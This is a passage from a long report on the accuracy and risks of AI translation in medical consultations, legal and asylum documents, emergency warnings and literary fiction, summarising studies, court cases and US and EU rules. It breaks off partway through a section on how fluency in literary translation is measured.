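| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All languages | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

At these rates, a consultation with ten such passages would have clinically significant errors in one or two of them in Spanish or Vietnamese, and in about four in the other languages. This is the most current of these trials, as it used the version of Google Translate available in early 2026.

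However, the interpreters worked from recordings rather than live speech, and a researcher read the doctors' words into a phone for the app, once per language. The app therefore avoided clinic noise and the doctors' accents, but it had to translate up to 140 words of rambling speech at once. A doctor who knows that an app is translating can use shorter sentences. The people who translated the results back may also have made errors that counted against the app or the interpreters. The interpreters had completed a four-week course but had no national certification, and the only Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four serious errors. With 14 passages per language, each error changes a language's error rate by about seven percentage points.

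A system built for clinics came closer to human interpreters. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app developed by their own university in Houston. Clinicians and patients acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat visits in English and Spanish, totaling 33 lines. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters from 1 to 5, although not every clinician rated every visit.

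The app scored within the study's margin of 0.3 points of the interpreters for terminology (4.75 compared with 4.81) and meaning (4.70 compared with 4.82). But it was less clear (4.36 compared with 4.88) and much less fluent (3.72 compared with 4.86), mostly because of misplaced pauses and a monotone voice. The synthetic voice may also have revealed to the raters which recordings came from the app, and the raters often disagreed with each other. The lines were also scripted, so they lacked the false starts and vague references of an ordinary consultation.

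The trial tested translation in both directions, which most clinical studies don't. Doctors also need to understand the patient, because a mistranslated symptom can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review that found AI translations from English were often accurate enough for short, simple messages, but errors were more common in long discussions and in translation into English.

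### Chinese consultations translated into Japanese

*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that real speech caused problems. The researchers recorded 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, containing 2,450 utterances. GPT-4o and Google Translate worked from transcripts, which a research assistant read aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology.

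Eight medical interpreters rated 40 of the utterances for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had a median score of 5, and the other two programs each had a median of 2. Fourteen Japanese speakers living in Taiwan rated 25 utterances for satisfaction and also preferred GPT-4o. An investigator chose the utterances and left out any that all three programs translated identically, so the scores are useful for comparing the programs but not for estimating how often each one makes errors in a whole consultation. The study didn't compare the programs with human interpreters or report what share of the errors were clinically significant.

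In one example, a relative said in Chinese that a patient's kidney index, a measure of kidney function, was very bad, but stumbled over the word for "index", whose first character can also mean "finger". Google Translate translated this into Japanese as a statement that the patient's finger and "kidney's index finger" were in a bad state. GPT-4o, whose prompt described this as a medical consultation, correctly referred to kidney function.

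But GPT-4o's translation also added a small detail. The relative said the patient really couldn't have any more injections. In GPT-4o's version, someone had told them so, which a doctor could take to mean that a colleague had already ruled out injections. The interpreters in the study liked how GPT-4o tidied up fragmented speech, but doing so can involve guessing what the speaker left out.

### How one instruction lost its meaning

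In one error that Feinberg and colleagues classed as clinically significant, a doctor said, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache." After translation and back-translation, this became "If you don't have a headache every morning." Feinberg and colleagues don't say which language was involved or whether the app or an interpreter made the error, but the app is more likely because it made 28 of the 32 clinically significant errors.

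The doctor's phrase has no main verb. The doctor had presumably just mentioned a medicine, so the listener could fill in "take it". "Every morning" is when to take it, and "even if" means the patient shouldn't skip a dose on days they feel well.

In the translation, "every morning" describes the headaches and the word "even" is missing. The daily instruction has become an incomplete conditional sentence, and the patient has to guess the rest. One natural guess is "If you don't have a headache every morning, you don't need it."

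Suppose the medicine was meant to prevent headaches. The patient might take it only on bad days, and the headaches would continue. At the next visit, the doctor might conclude that the medicine wasn't working and prescribe a higher dose or a different drug. Neither would have an obvious reason to suspect the translation.

Feinberg and colleagues and Kokorelias and colleagues both recommend checking patients' understanding with teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. If the doctor asked, "What will you do tomorrow if you wake up without a headache?", the patient's answer would probably expose the mistake, even through the same app. The doctor could then use sentences that are repetitive but make sense on their own: "Take one tablet every morning. Take it on days with a headache. Take it on days without a headache."

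### When the alternative is no translation

Many patients don't receive medical instructions in their own language. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. *Understanding Language Barriers within Patient Portals* (2026) reports that parents at Stanford's children's hospitals can use the patient portal's menus and send messages in Spanish, but the portal doesn't automatically translate clinical notes, reports or medication instructions.

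The main argument for using machine translation even where professionals are better is that a professional translation may arrive too late. A patient who needs to know which tablets to take tonight can't wait three days for one. In the 2019 study, Google Translate was only 92% accurate in Spanish and 81% in Chinese, but Khoong still called it "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all", according to ScienceBlog. Patients can also paste the English into a free app at home, so if the hospital refuses to use machine translation, they may rely on it anyway, without anyone checking the result.

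Family members are the other common substitute. They know the patient and can ask the doctor questions, but Feinberg and colleagues cite evidence that untrained interpreters make more clinically significant errors than professionals. Patients may also not want a relative to hear about a pregnancy or a mental illness, and a child shouldn't have to explain a cancer diagnosis. Even so, Chao and colleagues cite a review of 29 studies that found any kind of interpreting was better than none and in-person professionals gave the best results.

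The case against machine translation is that a bad translation can be worse than none. A mother who can't read English may call the hospital or ask a neighbour if she gets a page in English. If she gets a fluent translation with the wrong dose, she has no reason to ask anyone. Clinicians can also be too optimistic. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on translation apps in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in more than 80% of consultations, but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%.

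Another objection is that AI translation, adopted as a cheap stopgap, can become permanent. A hospital that can say every patient gets a translation has less reason to pay for interpreters. Speakers of smaller languages would lose most, because the software translates their languages worst and they are less likely to find someone else who can help.

Whether machine translation is a good choice for medical instructions depends mainly on the language and on what the patient would otherwise get. For a short Spanish instruction that the patient would otherwise get only in English, the evidence favours machine translation, since even older systems came close to professional translators. For Somali, a system that made clinically impactful errors in 92% of sections could easily do more harm than an English page and a phone call to an interpreter. These studies don't settle the question directly,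 because reviewers judged the translations and nobody measured whether patients took the right medicine or came back when they should have.

A hospital could give the patient a clearly labelled machine translation to take home, go through the doses with a telephone interpreter, and send a corrected version later. The machine translation would then need to be safe to use for only a day or two, and the patient would know that it might contain mistakes.

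### The US rule on human review

American hospitals can't make this choice on accuracy alone. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation that covers language help, 45 CFR 92.201, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations, which Martos and colleagues quote:

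- when "accuracy is essential"
- when the source text contains "complex, nonliteral or technical language"
- when the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the patient

Meeting any one of these criteria is enough to require a review. Discharge instructions usually meet at least one, since they contain doses, medical terms and warnings about when to seek help. A consent form would probably meet all three, while a parking notice might meet none. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation may be acceptable for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages where the software has met strict standards.

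Wu and colleagues described the review requirement as current law in April 2026. Federal agencies can amend their regulations, so hospitals should check the current text before changing their procedures.

The US rule is stricter than the risk ratings by Kokorelias and colleagues, who call for a bilingual check of routine discharge instructions only where feasible. The reviewer's qualifications also matter, since a nurse who speaks some Spanish isn't necessarily a qualified translator. The post-editing that Brewster and colleagues tested would fit the rule, provided that the translator checks the draft against the English.

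The review rule applies to written translations. Wu and colleagues note that organisations receiving federal money must provide free interpreting for conversations. Patients can still use an app on their own phones.

The rule makes translations safer if a reviewer is available. If no one is, a busy emergency department may hand out the English page instead, and the 8% figure suggests this happens often. That doesn't fulfil the duty to give patients meaningful access, but it may attract less attention than a harmful machine translation. Post-editing could reduce this problem by letting the same translators handle more than twice as many short documents, if hospitals also have someone on call when patients go home.

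## Courts, asylum claims and public warnings

Judges, police officers and immigration officials make decisions based on exact wording. A judge may compare an asylum seeker's translated statement with an interview from months earlier, and one wrong pronoun can make an honest applicant look like a liar. In the Tencent tests described earlier, leading models scored about as well on legal text as on everyday text, but an average score doesn't show whether a model chose the term that a particular country's law requires.

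### What makes official text demanding

Many legal terms refer to something that exists in only one country's law. Killman points out in *Machine translation and legal terminology* that such terms often have no straightforward translation, so translators find a different solution for each case. *Let's Tackle This Translation Task*, by Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber, gives the example of *Milizparlament*, the Swiss word for a parliament whose members keep their ordinary jobs. No other German-speaking legal system has the concept, so a translator has to explain it.

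Official wording also creates duties. "The tenant shall leave by 31 May" is an order, but changing "shall" to "may" turns it into permission. In Hong Kong, the Chinese and English texts of a statute are equally authentic (Xuan and Kit, 2025, *TransLaw*), so a mistranslation in a statute is a mistake in the law itself.

Legal writers use the same term for the same thing throughout a document, because a lawyer could argue that "the premises" on page 2 and "the property" on page 9 are different places. Automatic metrics can give a lower score to a translation that repeats terms in this way. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives an example from a text about cars that mentioned both "the boot lid" and "the trunk lid". The glossary prescribed one Polish term for both, but the metric COMETKiwi scored a translation with an unapproved synonym 0.13 higher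 than one that repeated the prescribed term. Developers who optimise for such a metric could therefore make their software worse at legal translation.

Someone also has to be accountable for the translation. A court can ask a translator who signed a certificate why they chose a particular word. It can't question software in the same way, and a chatbot may translate the same text differently the second time.

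### One legal reference in two countries

South Tyrol is a province of northern Italy where about 300,000 people speak German as their first language. They live under Italian law, so they need German names for Italian legal concepts. Di Natale and colleagues show how these names vary:

| Concept | Germany | Austria | Switzerland | South Tyrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil code | Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch | Allgemeines bürgerliches Gesetzbuch | Zivilgesetzbuch | Zivilgesetzbuch |
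| Collective agreement | Tarifvertrag | Kollektivvertrag | Gesamtarbeitsvertrag | Kollektivvertrag |

Suppose a landlord's lawyer writes in Italian to a German-speaking tenant and cites article 1571 of the *codice civile*, which defines a lease. A model might translate *codice civile* as *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, the most common name for a civil code in German text. But that is Germany's civil code, and a tenant who looked up section 1571 there would find a law on maintenance for divorced people who are too old to work.

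The correct German term for Italy's civil code in South Tyrol is *Zivilgesetzbuch*. Switzerland's civil code has the same name, so for a reader in Zurich the translator should add that the Italian code is meant. The right translation depends on which country's law applies and where the reader lives, and the sentence being translated may mention neither.

### Tests on legal German

Di Natale and colleagues tested models on 250 Italian sentences, each containing a legal term with more than one meaning. *Procedura concorsuale*, for example, can mean insolvency proceedings or a competitive examination for a public job. The prompt listed the correct German term and incorrect alternatives, and the model had to choose the one that fitted the sentence. The table shows how often models chose correctly, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

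| Models | Without reasoning | With the most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 73.6% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | 71.6% | 76.8% |

The GPT and DeepSeek rows each compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Guessing would have scored between a third and a half, because each term had only two or three possible translations. Ordinary users don't supply a list of possible translations, so they would probably get worse results from the same models. Newer models may do better. The test didn't include human translators for comparison.

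The models were better at recognising the area of law than the country. Di Natale and colleagues read the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen and found that it mostly treated legal German as a single variety. In one sentence, DeepSeek used *Bestandnehmer*, the South Tyrolean term for someone who leases property, but called the other party *Vermieter* (landlord) instead of the matching *Bestandgeber*. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the mismatched terms also appeared in the translation.

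Much of the missing information is already in bistro, a public database of about 14,000 Italian legal concepts with the German terms used in South Tyrol and, where available, in other countries. Di Natale and colleagues recommend connecting models to it. The same team created the WMT26 test suite on varieties of legal German, according to Machine Translate. Eurac Research's *LexEval-ST* project is developing a benchmark for AI-generated legal texts in South Tyrolean German.

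### Following a glossary

The terminology task at WMT26 (2026) tested how well systems follow a glossary of approved terms, like one a court or ministry might supply. The systems translated documents of about 2,000 words using a glossary that covered the whole collection, so many of its entries didn't apply to a given document. The texts covered engineering, medicine and finance but not law, so the task provides only indirect evidence about legal translation.

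Liao and Melero report how often the translations used the prescribed term, for the human reference and the leading systems among 22 submissions. These are some of the results:

| Translation | Average | English to Polish | Spanish to Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.4% | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Cozy | 95.0% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| TaT | 94.5% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
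| SalamandraTA | 94.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% |

The best systems almost matched the human reference on average, and several beat it in Polish. That doesn't make them better translators, because the score measures only whether the prescribed word appears, so a human translator who avoids an awkward repetition loses points. At SalamandraTA's rate, a contract that used glossary terms 40 times would differ from the glossary about twice, compared with once or twice in the human version.

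The organisers called their findings paper *The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them*. Liao and Melero's system, for example, can miss terms. It splits each document into chunks of about 500 words and gives the model only the glossary entries that its matching program finds in each chunk. If a term appears in a grammatical form that the program doesn't recognise, the model doesn't receive the approved translation. Legal English is also difficult because many of its terms look like ordinary words. "Charge", for example, can mean an accusation or a judge's instructions to a jury.

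Models also need to learn to override their usual choice of word. Liao and Melero found that their earlier model already used the right terms in nearly half of their training examples without a glossary, so they discarded those and kept the ones it got wrong. In a controlled experiment, training only on such hard examples produced 89.9% accuracy on the previous year's test, compared with 78.7% for training only on easy ones.

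Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, found a much larger gap between models and people. In one part of the task, models received an English sentence, a Turkish translation with faulty scientific terms, and an expert's hint for each term, and had to put the suggested terms into the translation with the right Turkish endings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 40% exactly right, compared with 60% for people. The models often kept the familiar term despite the hint.

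The Turkish test was stricter than WMT26's, which helps explain why the results seem to conflict. WMT26 ignored grammatical endings when it checked for a term, while Gebeşce and colleagues required an exact match. They also tested only terms that needed correction, so the 40% isn't a success rate for ordinary text. The human score probably comes from the trained annotators who built the dataset, most of them aged 18 to 25, and experienced translators might do better. GPT-5.2 was slightly better than people at finding the terms (0.87 compared with 0.83, where 1 is perfect).

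Forcing approved terms into a sentence can also damage the rest of it. Two teams had the same model, Llama 4 Scout, correct its own translations in full. One treated the glossary terms as fixed requirements and scored 36.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text. The other had the model reason about which terms fitted and scored 58.3. A ministry that adds a glossary to its software should check whole sentences as well as the terms.

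### A direct comparison with legal translators

Xuan and Kit compared two machine translations of a 2021 Hong Kong criminal judgment with the official Chinese translation. One came from GPT-4o alone, and the other from TransLaw, a system in which seven copies of GPT-4o had different jobs, such as looking up terms in the Hong Kong government's legal glossary or checking citations. Ten certified legal translators scored 200 paragraphs of each version from 0 to 10, without knowing which version was which.

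TransLaw scored highest for accuracy of legal meaning, while the official translation did better on coherence and style. TransLaw also had the highest combined score, which weighted accuracy at 60%, coherence at 30% and style at 10%, and it stayed first when the researchers changed the weights. But they conclude that human translators remain superior, which their combined score doesn't support.

The result is promising for machine translation, but it covers only one judgment. The court's bilingual judgments are public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on the official translation. The average scores could also hide an error that changed the meaning of the court's decision. Xuan and Kit cite less favourable studies, including one that concluded that machine translation was unsuitable for translating English legal texts into Arabic.

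The glossary and the checking steps made a large difference. GPT-4o scored 69.4 on an automatic metric when it translated alone and 85.1 as part of TransLaw. Removing the glossary lowered a smaller model's score from 81.9 to 77.1. Someone who pastes a court letter into a chatbot has neither the glossary nor the checks, so the translation is likely to be less accurate than TransLaw's.

### Police encounters, asylum claims and court cases

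The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, lists cases in which automated translation caused harm. Interpreters have a professional stake in such stories, but at least two of the cases are well documented elsewhere.

The US federal court case United States v. Cruz-Zamora arose from a 2017 traffic stop in Kansas. The driver spoke little English, so the police officer used Google Translate to ask for permission to search the car. The app produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The English verb "search" covers both meanings, but Spanish normally uses *registrar* for searching a car and *buscar* for looking for something. The driver appeared to agree, and the officer found drugs.

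In 2018 the court ruled that the driver hadn't knowingly consented, and it excluded the drugs from evidence. It also refused to excuse the mistake as an honest one, since the officer had more reliable ways to get a translation. Translating the Spanish back into English might not have caught the error, because software can easily turn *buscar* into "search".

The other case is the 2017 arrest of a Palestinian man who had posted an Arabic greeting on Facebook with a photo of himself beside a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. They released him a few hours later, after realising the mistake. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, a check that would probably have taken less than a minute.

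The evidence on asylum claims is weaker. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's claim because her written statement didn't match her interviews. She had said she was alone during a particular event, but the statement seemed to include other people. A translator who later reviewed the documents found that software had changed "I" to "we". This explanation is plausible and specific, but the account comes from the translator, not a published ruling.

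In *AA v SOSHD*, barrister Lee (2026) discusses a UK immigration tribunal case involving a witness letter translated with ChatGPT. Lee focuses on how much weight such a letter should carry as evidence and on the need to check documents before filing them. A doubtful translation can hurt a claim even if it contains no serious error, because the tribunal may give the letter less weight.

These cases show that translation errors can hurt either the government or the individual. The prosecution in Kansas lost its evidence because of an error, and the asylum applicant apparently lost her claim because of one. The cases don't show how often machine translation affects official decisions, since uneventful translations don't make the news and some errors probably go unnoticed because nobody compares the documents again.

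### Emergency and weather warnings

Even an accurate translation of a warning is useless if it arrives too late, so the best way to translate a warning depends on how much time people have.

Suppose a tornado will arrive in 15 minutes and people need five minutes to reach shelter. Software translates the warning in one minute, with a 2% chance of an error that leaves readers unaware of the danger. A human translator takes 12 minutes, with a 0.2% chance of such an error. If 10,000 people rely on the translation, an average of 9,800 can act on the machine version in time. The human version arrives with only three minutes left, so nobody has time to reach shelter. For a heatwave forecast a day ahead, both versions arrive in time, and the human one makes an average of 180 more people aware of the danger.

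With a public warning, unlike a private translation, everyone gets the same text. A serious error therefore misleads all 10,000 people at once, which these averages don't show. Agencies can reduce this risk by having people translate standard warnings in advance, leaving software to fill in only the place, time and type of danger. Translators can also settle difficult terms beforehand, such as the Spanish word *aviso*. It can mean a warning or just a notice, so readers may not realise how urgent the message is.

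The US National Weather Service began using AI translation from the company Lilt in 2023. The automated translations stopped when the contract lapsed in April 2025, then resumed later that month. During the interruption, the researcher Joseph Trujillo-Falcón told the Associated Press about a Spanish-speaking family in Kentucky who had ignored a tornado alert in English in 2021 but took shelter when it arrived in Spanish.

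This is a single story, and it is stronger evidence for translating warnings than for using AI to do it. Direct evidence on whether people understand and act on machine-translated warnings is hard to find. A useful evaluation would ask readers what they would do and how soon, because a translation can score well and still sound less urgent than the original.

### What authorities require

US immigration rules make a person responsible for a translation's accuracy. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), anyone who submits a foreign-language document to the immigration service must include a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate from that language. Immigration courts have a similar rule, 8 CFR 1003.33.

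Neither rule mentions AI or requires a professional qualification, so someone who knows both languages can correct a machine draft and sign the certificate. An applicant who can't read English can't honestly certify ChatGPT's output. The certificate gives the authorities someone to question, though it doesn't prove that the translation is right.

The federal Court Interpreters Act requires judges to use a certified interpreter in cases brought by the US government if a party or witness needs one to follow the proceedings or communicate. If no certified interpreter is reasonably available, the judge can use another qualified one.

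Federal policy has become more favourable to AI for other communication with the public. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on services for people with limited English. In July 2025 the Justice Department encouraged agencies to consider using AI and machine translation responsibly to communicate with people who have limited English. That guidance left the certification rules for immigration documents in place, and health care has its own rule on human review.

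In European Union criminal cases, Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects who don't understand the language of the proceedings a right to written translations of essential documents, including charges and judgments. The translations must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair. The directive doesn't specify who or what produces the first draft, so a court could use software, but the translation would still have to meet that standard.

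GCTranslate, the Canadian federal government's own AI translator, made a large number of errors in its first six months, according to MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026). To tell whether it is worse than the alternatives, we would also need to know how much text it translated, how serious the errors were, and whether staff corrected them before anyone relied on the translations.

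### How far to use it

The best argument for wider use of AI translation is that authorities will never pay people to translate everything. Xuan and Kit consider it unrealistic for experts to translate all of Hong Kong's case law by hand. They estimate that professionally translating the judgment in their test would cost $1,390, at 12 cents a word. TransLaw cost 35 cents, or about $464 with human editing at 4 cents a word, so a court could publish three edited translations for the price of one professional translation.

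That estimate holds only if the editing is both quick and good enough. A legal translator who checks every term and citation may need more time than the standard rate covers, and one who works faster may miss an error in text that reads smoothly. Such errors would often harm people who already have little power in the proceedings. An asylum seeker who can't read the English statement can't correct it, and may learn about the mistake only when the claim fails.

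Lawyers can get much of the saving from machine translation, with less risk, by using it to decide which documents need a professional translator. Suppose a case involves 500,000 words of foreign-language emails. Translating them all professionally at 12 cents a word would cost $60,000. If software helps the lawyers find the 5% that matter, translating only those would cost $3,000. The software may still make an important email look irrelevant, so someone who reads the language should check a sample of the rejected ones.

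## Novels, humour and other creative text

Legal translators have to stick to approved terms, but literary translators often have to depart from the literal meaning to preserve other things readers respond to, such as the narrator's voice and the rhythm of the sentences. If an author hides the narrator's sex, a translator working into Russian has to hide it too, although Russian past-tense verbs normally reveal it. If a character quotes a line that readers of the original know, the translator needs a line that new readers will also recognise.

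Puns are an extreme case. Take "A bicycle can't stand on its own because it's two-tired." The joke depends on "two-tired" sounding like "too tired". A French translator could end the sentence in several accurate ways:

- *parce qu'il a deux pneus* (because it has two tyres)
- *parce qu'il est trop fatigué* (because it is too tired)
- *parce qu'il a deux pneus et qu'il est trop fatigué* (because it has two tyres and is too tired)

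The first is a dull remark, the second is baffling, and the third explains a joke that is missing from the French. *Parce qu'il est crevé* is a better ending because *crevé* means both "exhausted" and "punctured". But this version drops the number two and adds a puncture, so an annotator looking for errors of meaning could mark it down twice and give the only funny translation the lowest accuracy score.

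### A reader study of 15 novels

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, compared published English translations of 15 critically acclaimed novels with AI translations. Five of the novels were written in French, five in Polish and five in Japanese. The English editions came out in 2025 or 2026, so the AI models were less likely to have seen them in training. The team used the opening of each book, about 8,000 words or 30 printed pages.

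The AI translations came from two coding agents, which are AI programs that can work through long tasks and many files. They worked in stages:

1. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, analysed the original and wrote guidelines on matters such as tone and recurring terms.
2. Codex, running GPT-5.4, translated the text in chunks of about 1,000 tokens.
3. Codex reviewed each chunk for faithfulness, and Claude Code reviewed it for voice and style. Chunks with major problems went back for revision, usually up to twice.
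4. Codex reviewed the whole excerpt for literary quality and consistency. If it fell short, Claude Code revised it, again up to twice.

This pipeline may not be much better than a simpler one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the whole excerpt and then edits it. In a trial of five set-ups on 16 other books, the pipeline received five first-choice votes and the simpler set-up received four.

The 15 participants read between 12 and 120 books a year, mostly in English. Each read both versions of two books without knowing which was which. Each book had two readers, who started with different versions. After at least a day's break, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and poor phrases and choosing the version they preferred.

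| Measure | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred whole excerpt | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Preferred passage | 522 of 772 | 250 of 772 |
| Strongly preferred passage | 205 | 54 |
| Readers willing to continue (4 or 5 out of 5) | 66% | 54% |
| Words marked as good, per 1,000 | 107.8 | 68.5 |
| Words marked as poor, per 1,000 | 42.9 | 100.7 |

The preference for human translation was statistically significant for passages (68%) but not for whole excerpts (63%). These shares are similar, so the results may differ mainly because there was less data on whole excerpts. A study would need roughly 110 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 63%, and this one had 30 comparisons of whole excerpts. The 772 passage comparisons aren't independent either, because they come from only 15 readers and 15 books, but the statistical model allowed for this.

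The two readers of each book preferred the same version of the whole excerpt in only six of 15 cases. They would have agreed in about eight if each had chosen at random, with a 63% chance of picking the human version. They agreed more often on individual passages, 64% of the time overall and 80% when both thought one version was much better.

Readers preferred the machine translation in 4% to 88% of passages, depending on the book. The original language made almost no difference. The 88% was for *Hooked: A Novel of Obsession*, where both readers consistently preferred the machine's version, so a published human translation is not always better to read.

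Quality also varied more within the machine versions. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine passages, compared with 12% of the human ones. The machine version of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye* reads "legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing", where the published translation has "your legs won't do what they're told to". The machine's wording is understandable, but 30 pages of it would be tiring. Sentence structure was the most common complaint about the machine versions, appearing in half of the comments on what stood out as bad.

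Readers who preferred a machine version often found it more engaging or thought a particular word fitted better. For example, some preferred "bento containers" to "plastic containers".

### Why readers couldn't spot the machine

After reading both versions, readers correctly identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, which is close to chance. Of the 20 guesses they made with high confidence, eight were wrong. Some readers relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it uses more dashes or avoids swearing, which didn't help. Readers mentioned overly literal phrasing somewhat more often when they guessed correctly.

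In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine translation. Ferstler and colleagues conclude that readers tend to prefer the translation they believe to be human. But readers stated their preference before making this final guess, so they may instead have assumed that the better version had to be the human one. Giving some readers false labels would help separate the two explanations.

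Professional training may not help readers much in recognising AI-written fiction. In an experiment in EAMT's *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026), 69 professional translators read three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a human author. About 16% could tell the AI stories from the human one, but almost as many got them the wrong way round. The stories were originals, not translations, so translated fiction might be easier or harder to identify.

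### Why automatic scores favoured the machine

All the automatic metrics in the reader study scored the machine translations higher. LiTransProQA, an AI judge that answers questions about a literary translation's quality, gave them an average of 0.996 out of 1, compared with 0.920 for the human translations. This isn't a fair test, because the agents had used a modified version of the same questions to review their drafts. But COMETKiwi, which wasn't used in the translation process, also scored the machine translations higher (0.760 compared with 0.722). Across the passages, the metrics' scores had a weak or negative correlation with readers' preferences.

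One likely reason is that human translators change more. *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (The Publisher, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the same passages by Vitalii Vlasiuk, an AI engineer and co-founder of the company Transept. He found that AI systems kept 89% to 98% of the units of meaning, while the published translators reworked the text far more. Vlasiuk concludes that AI judges can catch clumsy phrasing but have trouble valuing a distinctive literary voice.

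*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) found the same bias. Experienced literary translators marked errors and creative departures from the source in human, machine and post-edited translations, across three genres and three language pairs. The AI judges favoured machine translations and penalised creative and culturally appropriate solutions. Both AI judges and conventional metrics did worse on genres that are more literary, such as poetry. A publisher who used scores from either to choose between translations could reject the one readers would prefer.

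### Other languages and other books

The main reader study tested only translation into English, which Ferstler and colleagues chose because language models are especially strong in it. They also ran a small test with two other books, translating one from Japanese into Spanish, French and Polish and the other from Polish into Japanese. Five native speakers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of them correctly identified the machine translation. The French reader preferred the machine version overall but chose the human one in 17 of 22 passages.

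The problems were often basic. Where the human translator wrote *nekrolog*, the ordinary Polish word for an obituary, the machine wrote a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". But readers can be wrong too, as when the Spanish reader rejected *librerías de viejo*, an established term for second-hand bookshops, as unidiomatic.

This test had so few readers, most of them researchers and volunteers, that it can't reliably measure the gap, but it is a good reason not to assume that the English results apply elsewhere. The main study also can't show how well machine translation works over a whole novel, or how AI would do with a formulaic thriller, where voice may matter less. The models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

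### Why fiction looked easy at WMT

Fiction was the easiest text type at WMT in 2025, which seems to conflict with readers' preference for human translators. Much of the difference comes from the choice of texts. The English fiction was a single amateur story that, unlike the news, speech and social media texts, had not been selected for difficulty. The Japanese fiction was two short stories from 1938 and 1942, which Kocmi and colleagues chose partly because modern readers would find the prose accessible.

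The participants also had different tasks. WMT's annotators marked errors and gave scores, while Ferstler's readers read for half an hour or more and said whether they wanted to continue. An annotator might mark a sentence such as the one about legs that "refuse obedience" as a minor error, or not mark it. The two results are compatible if machines now make few outright mistakes in simple fiction but still write less enjoyable prose than a good translator.

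### What AI revision improves

Developers often have a model revise a draft translation to improve it. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested this on the fiction from WMT's 2024 test, with nine models and seven language pairs. Professional translators evaluated drafts and revisions by four of the models, more than a million words in total. The table shows how the scores changed when a model revised its own draft with a simple instruction to improve it. Scores run up to 100, and higher is better.

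| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Revision made the text read better, but accuracy fell in three of the four models. It improved only in GPT-OSS, which had the weakest drafts. A more elaborate procedure, with separate steps for research, drafting, revision and proofreading, lowered the overall score of all four models. So adding stages to a pipeline like the one in the reader study wouldn't necessarily improve it.

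When revising, the models were no more likely to change words they had been unsure about than words they had been confident about, so they didn't seem to look for problems and fix them, as human editors usually do. Tan and colleagues argue that a model rewrites a text towards its own style. Consistent with this, the score of a strong model's draft fell from 85.7 to 75.9 after a weak model revised it once.

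In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed about 52% of segments, while AI models changed between 87% and 99% of the segments in human translations. The models tended to keep literal wording and rewrite freer wording, while human editors did the reverse. Both tendencies were weak, with correlations of about −0.10 for one model and 0.03 for the humans, and the study used fairly small open models. Still, a translator who asks a chatbot to polish a chapter should compare the result with the draft, because the chatbot may have removed the most inventive phrases.

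### Fluency and faithfulness

Translators have long debated whether a translation should read like an original or stay close to the foreign text. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) looked for a trade-off between these aims in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. They compared human translations with those by Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open model.

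To measure fluency, they replaced every word with its grammatical category, so that only the sentence structure remained. They then trained a program to tell translated paragraphs from ones originally written in English. The fluency score is the program's estimate of the probability that a paragraph is an original:

fluency = 1 − P(translation given the paragraph's grammar)

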